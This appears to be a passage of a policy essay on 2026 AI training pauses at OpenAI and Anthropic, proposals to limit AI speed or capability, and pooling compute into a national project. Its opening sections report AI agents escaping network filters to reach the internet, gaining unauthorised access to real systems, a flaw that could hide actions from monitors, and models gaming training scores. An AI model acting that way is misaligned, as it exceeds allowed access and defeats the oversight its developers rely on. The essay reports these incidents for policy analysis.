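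The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. An agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot, although OpenAI's safety plan had assumed the agent could not get onto the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, it then suspended all other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models until it had closed the gap and tested its defences further. OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer, so the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) connects the pause with those incidents.

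OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that this was 11 days after the pause began. That count starts on the day OpenAI stopped the first run. The wider suspension came later and was probably shorter. OpenAI also said that it had resumed "internal inference", which suggests that customers could use its models throughout the pause.

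During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems. They found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. That is a useful result for less than two weeks' work. But in an earlier review, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had also found weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

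### Anthropic's pauses and its delayed training run

Anthropic had slowed some of its work before the summer. In reinforcement learning, a model trains in "environments", which are sets of tasks with tools and a scoring program. If a model can get a high score by cheating, it may learn to cheat elsewhere. By the spring Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them, so in April it froze all changes to them for about a month. It flagged more than 10 per cent of those in use for problems such as broken tasks or scores that a model could game, and returned them to use only after repairs.

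In July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. It then paused its higher-risk environments on unreleased models for several weeks. The pause did not cover lower-risk training. By 31 August the company had resumed most of its reinforcement learning, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), but some environments were still awaiting human review or a better automatic monitor.

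On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay, of at least six weeks. The company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to protect the weights better against theft and improve its alignment work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the run begin. Anthropic had already told investors in October, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. The commentary accepts that the schedule probably did change, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Meanwhile Anthropic kept releasing models, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more in November.

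Amodei reportedly expects continuing research to make up for part of the delay. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, algorithms provide about 40 per cent of the growth in effective compute (ln 3 ÷ ln 15). Six weeks of research would then recover about two and a half of the lost weeks, or three and a half if algorithms improve tenfold a year. If Anthropic also had more chips ready by January, it could recover much of the rest. The model would come out later than planned but would be better than if training had started in November.

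### Where the idle chips went

The July restrictions sharply reduced the compute that OpenAI used for reinforcement learning, because its teams had to rebuild their work inside the restricted systems. In August a second set of restrictions applied only to Astra, and OpenAI's researchers mostly put the freed chips to other uses. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the number of GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent in the week after 7 August. The number allocated to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the drop.

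These percentages also show that the restricted part was small. If Astra-class work used *A* GPUs before that week, other models gained 0.85 × 0.592*A*, or about 0.5*A*. That increased their GPUs by 17.2 per cent, so they had started with about 2.9*A*. Astra-class work had therefore used roughly a quarter of the total, which fell by only about 2 per cent.

In the same month, OpenAI recorded more experiments per active researcher than in any month since it began counting in January 2025. It did so despite the restrictions, helped by more compute and better AI tools. This supports the commenter's prediction that most other research would continue under a cap on the largest runs. The compute moved to other research within a week, and researchers could use it to develop methods to apply later to the restricted models.

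The slowdowns also bear on the claim that a pause would reduce demand for chips. CBS News reported that Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China made up about 2 per cent of its revenue in the three months to late October, which implies total revenue of roughly $120 billion. Epoch AI's chip sales data, current to November, show no statistically significant slowdown. Neither source suggests that the pauses hurt sales. But customers had ordered the chips Nvidia delivered that autumn well before the pauses, and because of existing contracts, any change in their plans would not show in sales for a year or more.

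New commitments are a better guide to what companies expect. In the newsletter where it explained its August slowdown, OpenAI also announced that it was joining a data-centre project of about 8 gigawatts in Ohio. Including servers but not cooling, 20,000 H100s draw about 25 megawatts, so 8 gigawatts would run about six million of them. OpenAI evidently did not expect to need less compute. Its new safeguards also add to demand, since it estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the inference compute it monitors.

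None of this shows how a long, compulsory pause would affect demand. Chip buyers had no reason to expect a lasting halt, since OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards. The essay that predicted a fall in demand was about a pause long enough to change what companies could expect to earn from better models.

### Whether capability jumped afterwards

The models released since the pauses provide little evidence about catch-up growth. The large run that OpenAI restarted when it was about to release Astra was for future versions, so Astra could not have benefited. Claude Opus 5.5 came out three weeks after Anthropic reported that most of its reinforcement learning had resumed, so most of the model's ability probably comes from earlier work.

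OpenAI's published measurements of how well its models predict text improved greatly in 2026. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, describes a huge leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to an unreleased model. But the improvement began with GPT-5.3, well before the summer, and OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term investment in research and compute. The measurements also cover only pretraining, while the pauses mainly stopped reinforcement learning, so a burst of reinforcement learning in October would not appear in them.

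Independent comparisons are too coarse to show an effect of two weeks. Epoch AI's estimate of how far the best Chinese models trail American ones has varied between four and fourteen months since 2023.

The slowdowns could have had only a very small effect. With effective compute growing fifteenfold a year, a two-week halt in everything that depends on it would create a backlog of 15^(14/365), or about 1.11. Developers would then have 11 per cent more effective compute to draw on than if it had not grown during the halt, a difference well within the 30 per cent error that the European Commission allows developers when they estimate their own training compute. To make up the two weeks over the next three months, a company would need to work only about 15 per cent faster. A complete six-week halt would create a backlog of only 1.37.

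There is also no steady earlier trend to compare with. Amodei thinks AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems have become better at building their successors. Someone who compared the months before and after the pauses would probably find an acceleration and could easily mistake it for catch-up growth.

The restarts were also gradual. OpenAI checked each kind of work separately before resuming it, and the new monitoring and isolation rules stayed in place. In this respect the slowdowns resemble the two biology moratoria, where rules replaced the halt, more than the nuclear test moratorium. They are good evidence that a company can stop part of its training, fix something and restart without an obvious leap, but they provide almost no evidence about what would happen if a government held back the whole industry for three years and then lifted the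 restrictions.

### Putting a limit on speed

Many people who welcomed the pauses wanted something more dependable. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than separate decisions by each company. OpenAI expects to pause again as new problems emerge, but it has no timetable, and its competitors don't have to pause when it does.

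In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei argues that companies should slow the improvement of their models without halting training. He thinks the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Today's models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so he thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to Belrose's view that alignment researchers need capable systems to work on, but Amodei concludes that it is now time to slow down.

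His plan had three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, then coordinate with one another and with democratic governments. Finally, governments would seek agreements with countries such as China. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control, and pacing of the most advanced systems. Amodei still rejects a full pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would get ahead. In response, thezvi asks whether he would want a pause if every country took part.

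The speed limit would be a waiting period. Anthropic says it will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the state of the art before using that model for research meant to make later models more capable. During that time, it may still use the model for safety and security work. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

Suppose a developer produces a new generation of models every 120 days, and each generation does essential work on the next. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 134 days and slow progress by about 10 per cent, while a 90-day wait would lengthen it to 210 days and slow progress by 43 per cent. If better AI had cut the cycle to 30 days, the same 90-day wait would slow progress by 75 per cent. A wait of a given length therefore slows progress most when progress is fastest, and a 90-day wait would limit any developer to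 about four generations a year. These slowdowns are upper limits, because people and older models can go on working during the wait.

A waiting period would leave only a small backlog, because effective compute growing fifteenfold a year not quite doubles in 90 days, and everyone knows in advance when the wait will end. But a separate wait for each new model would give developers a reason to produce fewer models with larger improvements between them. A developer could train one model with ten times the compute of the last and wait once, instead of taking two smaller steps and waiting twice. The rule could slow progress overall and still make it somewhat lumpier.

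It would also be hard to enforce. Much of the research that makes a model more reliable also makes it more capable, and under Anthropic's voluntary rule the company decides which work counts as safety. Embedded evaluators could check these decisions, but thezvi finds that the companies have not given them full employee access, partly to protect trade secrets.

### Putting a limit on capability

OpenAI's proposal would stop developers at an agreed level of capability. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set it out on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token of text it has not seen in training. Its logarithm is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower value means better prediction. The middle column below converts each value into a typical probability, assuming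 natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Further major capabilities, not yet known |

A small gain in prediction can thus accompany a large gain in what a model can do. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each limit only after reaching a milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He thinks AI could produce many better pretraining methods as early as 2027, too quickly for safety research to keep up.

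A perplexity limit would hold back progress from better algorithms, which a ceiling on FLOP mostly lets through. Those algorithms would pile up along with chips and money, so the backlog would be larger. At the growth rates used earlier for hardware, algorithms and spending, a one-year limit would leave a backlog of almost eightfold, and a two-year limit nearly sixtyfold. Whether the backlog caused a jump would depend on how far away the next limit was. A series of limits set close together would release it in steps.

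Pachocki acknowledges that the measure has a serious gap, because training a model to reason at length makes it much more capable without improving its perplexity. As thezvi points out, OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly all the progress of those years. Developers who reached a perplexity limit would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning, just as navies that could not build battleships built large cruisers.

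Companies also can't yet compare their scores. OpenAI reported results on its own internal code, which its rivals don't have, and models that divide text into tokens differently get different scores. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), which cites Reuters, the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Without those details, developers could not know how long they would have to stop or whether their rivals had stopped.

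The choice between the two limits depends on which danger one fears most. A limit on speed gives people time to adapt and creates little backlog, but it lets developers eventually reach any level of capability, whether or not anyone can control the result. A limit on capability can prevent a dangerous system from being built for as long as the limit holds, but the backlog grows in the meantime. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* says it would be better to limit risk directly, with independent assessors deciding whether a company stays below a maximum such as a 1 per cent risk per month of human extinction or a similar catastrophe. A monthly risk of 1 per cent would add up to about 11 per cent over a year. Nobody can yet measure such a risk to within a few per cent, so a law based on it would depend heavily on the assessors' judgement.

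### Limits on new data centres

Some American politicians have tried to slow construction instead. Texas paused grid approvals for data centres in August 2026, and there are proposals for a federal moratorium. The main objection to such limits is that they leave existing compute untouched. Colossus 2 alone could support a training run far bigger than Grok 4's, and OpenAI's experience in August shows how quickly a developer can switch chips between uses. Owners could also put better chips in the same buildings, or build in other states and countries.

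However, a moratorium on construction would probably leave less of a backlog than a cap on training runs. Companies have little reason to buy chips they cannot plug in, because newer ones soon make them obsolete. When the moratorium ended, they would still have to build the sites and connect them to power, which takes years for the largest ones. Many companies might start building at once, as three navies did in 1937. But the new computing power would arrive well after the law had changed, and other people could anticipate it.

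## Pooling computing power in one national project

A government could also make AI progress jump without lifting any limit on computing power, by bringing chips that now belong to many companies under one owner. It could set up a state programme, approve a merger, or require a training licence that only one or two companies could get. The jump would be large if the chips are now spread across many owners and each uses only a small share of its chips for its biggest training run.

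### Who holds the chips

A few American companies own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. Google had about a quarter, or 5 million H100 equivalents, and Meta had about a tenth. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled or rented chips.

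The companies that own AI chips often don't build the most advanced models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their chips from cloud companies, while Google and Meta use many of theirs for recommendations and advertising, or rent them out. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and inference combined.

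| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Together they used 6.1 million, a little under a third of the 20 million that manufacturers had sold by then.

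A single training run takes far less computing power. At 40 per cent utilisation, training Grok 4 in 90 days would have taken about 160,000 H100s. That is under 1 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025 and about a quarter of xAI's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training of models it released. If OpenAI had spent that $500 million on one three-month run, it would have used 40 per cent of its research chips during those months. In 2025 research used about half of OpenAI's computing power, so a run using the same share of research chips would have taken about a fifth of the company's total.

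### How far pooling would move the largest run

Suppose five owners have equal numbers of chips and each puts 20 per cent of them into its largest run.

1. Each owner has a fifth of all the chips, so the largest run uses 4 per cent of them.
2. One owner takes over all the chips and puts half of them into a single run.
3. The largest run grows from 4 to 50 per cent of the chips, or 12.5-fold.
4. At fivefold growth a year, that is worth ln 12.5 ÷ ln 5, or about 1.6 years.

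Pooling accounts for a factor of five, or one year. The remaining factor of 2.5 comes from putting a larger share of the chips into one run, which any of the five owners could do without taking over the others.

The five developers have unequal amounts of compute, so merging them would gain less than if they were equal. OpenAI used 28 per cent of their combined compute, so a merger would multiply the largest stock of compute by 3.5 and the largest training run by about 9. A state that took over every chip belonging to the five biggest owners would have about eight times as many as OpenAI and could do a training run 20 times as large, an increase equal to 1.9 years of growth in the largest runs.

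Effective compute grows about fifteenfold a year, so by that measure the same 12.5-fold increase equals about 11 months of growth. That is far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a substantial jump, but it is longer than the gap between the best American and Chinese models.

Pooling could also happen only once. After that, the largest run could grow only as fast as the supply of chips, about 2.6-fold a year at the latest rate. If separate companies' largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would catch up with the pooled run after nearly four years. By then, one company would be using half of all the chips for a single run. Pooling would therefore concentrate compute sooner than present trends would, and growth would then slow.

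A licensing rule would have a weaker effect. If only two of the five equal owners could get a licence, and they rented the other three owners' chips, each would have 2.5 times as many chips as before, an increase equal to about seven months of growth. Companies already rent chips from each other without a licensing rule. Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone has about 300,000 H100 equivalents, a quarter of what Anthropic was using in December 2025.

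The market is also concentrating compute, though more gradually than a national project would. Epoch AI considers a case where OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. After five years, they would have about 80 per cent. A state programme that began then would have much less left to pool.

### An American "Manhattan Project"

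In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated how large a training run such a programme could do by the end of 2027. They assumed that the government would combine private companies' chips and that spending would reach a share of GDP similar to the peak of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme. Apollo's spending peaked at 0.8 per cent of GDP, which would be about $244 billion a year today.

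Berg and Ho first worked out what $244 billion a year would buy over three years, assuming that a fifth would go on costs other than hardware and that performance per dollar would improve by 30 per cent a year. A 100-day run on those chips would use 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. They then extended the trend in Nvidia's sales to American customers, which gave 27 million H100 equivalents. An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so at 40 per cent utilisation those chips would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. Their headline figure is 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and 400 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

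Most of that 400-fold increase would happen without a project. If the largest run grows fivefold a year from Grok 4 in mid-2025, it will reach about 2.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2027. The project's run would be seven times as large, or 1.2 years ahead of that trend. Berg and Ho estimate an acceleration of about two years and attribute about one of those years to combining the chips.

Berg and Ho's estimate of the power supply looks too optimistic. They calculated that 27 million H100 equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, less than the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity that companies planned to install in 2027. But according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the first 15 million already required more than 10 gigawatts. At that rate, 27 million would need 18 gigawatts. Newer, more efficient chips would lower that figure, but Berg and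 Ho also seem to have scaled down the power to match 40 per cent utilisation. A busy chip draws most of its rated power even if it reaches only 40 per cent of its rated speed. The project would probably have to use several sites.

Spending in 2026 has made Berg and Ho's assumptions about money and chips look modest. Epoch AI expected total investment in AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during the year, or about 3 per cent of American GDP. If the world's stock grows 2.6-fold in 2026, it will end the year at 52 million H100 equivalents, of which the five largest owners will hold about 37 million. That is over a third more than Berg and Ho's project would have had a year later, and private companies will have paid for it. To make such a training run possible, a government would need the power to make the owners use their chips together, but it would no longer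 need to spend on the scale of Apollo.

### What pooling changes in the Hanson–Yudkowsky dispute

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 argument about whether one small team's AI could quickly get far ahead of everyone else's. "Foom" is their word for a very fast rise in capability as an AI improves itself.

The economist Robin Hanson argues that most of the value of innovation usually comes from many small improvements, and that big ones are rare. One firm's product can leap ahead if a small team has a good secret, but a country's economy combines so many products that it grows steadily. An AI that could do nearly all human mental work would need a range of abilities more like a country's than a product's. Hanson therefore expects many teams to build it while borrowing from one another, with none of them far ahead.

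In 2017 Yudkowsky replied by citing AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind had just built to play the board game Go. It learned only by playing against itself, without the knowledge people had built up over centuries, and surpassed human players within three days. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky argues that a simple design had replaced accumulated expertise and let one laboratory pull well ahead. In about two years, computers had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to far surpassing people, even though the program did not redesign itself. Hanson answered that his theory allows leaps in narrow tasks such as Go, and that one big gain is as weak a guide to the usual size of gains as one big earthquake is to the usual size of earthquakes.

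Hanson then suggested a way to test whether AI research is unusually lumpy. Some scientific papers get far more citations than others, but the distribution looks much the same in most fields once each paper's citations are divided by the field's average. If AI research were lumpier, its citations should be more concentrated in a few papers than they are in other fields, which Hanson did not expect to be the case.

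Progress in language models since then partly supports both men's views. The models acquired a wide range of abilities from a fairly simple design and a lot of compute, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest, but the leading developers have stayed within months of one another, as Hanson expected. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds no convincing argument that AI is more likely than other technologies to make a large jump, though it treats the question as open.

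Pooling could produce a big step even if Hanson is right about innovation. His argument relies on the separate advances of many teams averaging out, but a merger would leave one team, and its largest training run would suddenly be 12.5 times as large. Epoch AI doubts that rivals could make up for a tenfold gap in compute by copying ideas, partly because a company that learns of a new method still has to spend months on its own training run.

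But if most progress comes from small improvements that teams share, a secret national project would lose many of them. After one large step, it would improve more slowly than the companies it replaced. Yudkowsky's 2008 argument points the other way. He thought a sudden gain in hardware could push a slowly self-improving AI past the threshold where its improvements become self-sustaining. He supposed, for illustration, that 10,000 times the computing power might make an AI improve things only ten times as fast. On the same curve, 12.5 times the chips would less than double its speed. That gain would matter a great deal to a system close to the threshold but very little to one far below it.

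### Distance, mixed chips, preparation and lost sales

A purely administrative merger would leave the chips in many separate data centres. If the pooled project lost a third of its computing power by training across distant sites, its largest training run would still be more than eight times as large as before.

The chips also differ. TPUs make up almost 4 million of Google's 5 million H100 equivalents, and Anthropic's site in Indiana had about 500,000 H100 equivalents of Amazon's Trainium chips at the end of 2025. Engineers have to adapt programs written for one kind of chip before running them on another, and in a run that mixed several kinds, the faster chips might have to wait for the slower ones. H100 equivalents don't reflect these difficulties because they compare only peak speeds. However, Nvidia's chips make up over 60 per cent of all AI compute. A project that needed half the total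 for one run could use only Nvidia chips and leave the others to serve customers, though it would still have to adapt software written for TPUs or Trainium.

Preparing for a very large training run would take longer than the change of ownership. Developers first do a series of smaller runs to find faults that appear only as models grow. Berg and Ho suggest that this is partly why training GPT-4.5 took OpenAI longer than expected. Six months of such work could take as much as six months off the project's 1.6-year head start. The project could shorten the delay by growing in stages, but that would also split the jump into stages.

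If one run took half of all the chips and customers were already using half, as they were at OpenAI in 2025, the project could keep serving everyone only by stopping all its other research, including the experiments that produce better algorithms. Otherwise it would have to turn customers away. Anthropic's annual revenue rate was reportedly approaching $45 billion in May 2026, so closing its services for 100 days would have cost it about $12 billion. A government could afford to compensate the company, but the company's customers would still lose tools they rely on.

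### Whether a single project could go slower

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) explains why pooling might make it easier to slow down later. A company that pauses today may lose its place to a competitor, but a single Western project would have no Western competitors. If pooling also sped up early progress and widened the project's lead over China, the project could use some of that lead to slow down for safety work when the most dangerous systems came within reach.

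A 12.5-fold increase in training compute would add about a year to the American lead, at the Institute for Progress's rate of 13 months for a 16-fold advantage. It would add about six months if distillation kept cancelling half the advantage. The project could use the extra lead to pause for six months to a year and still be as far ahead as American developers are now.

That works only if China does not pool its chips too. If it did, its largest run could grow by a similar factor, and both countries would reach dangerous systems sooner with the same gap between them. Forethought thinks an American project would probably prompt China to speed up and try harder to steal the model's weights. China might also try to slow the Americans down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. A single project could protect its weights better than several companies, but it would be a more tempting target.

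Politics might also keep the project from using its lead to pause. Leaders who had justified taking over private companies by the need to beat China would find it hard to explain why the project should stop while it was winning. Forethought adds that regulation could reduce racing between companies without merging them, and that competition sometimes improves safety because rivals look for faults in one another's models. Bureaucracy might slow a large state project, but it would not ensure that the project slowed down at the right moment.

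Forethought tentatively concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. MAGIC, a proposal for a single international body, has the same problem. One suggested remedy is to limit the project to pretraining models and testing their safety, while many private companies adapt the models and sell access to them. Forethought doubts that the project would keep following such rules once it was powerful enough to ignore them, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling good models to survive.
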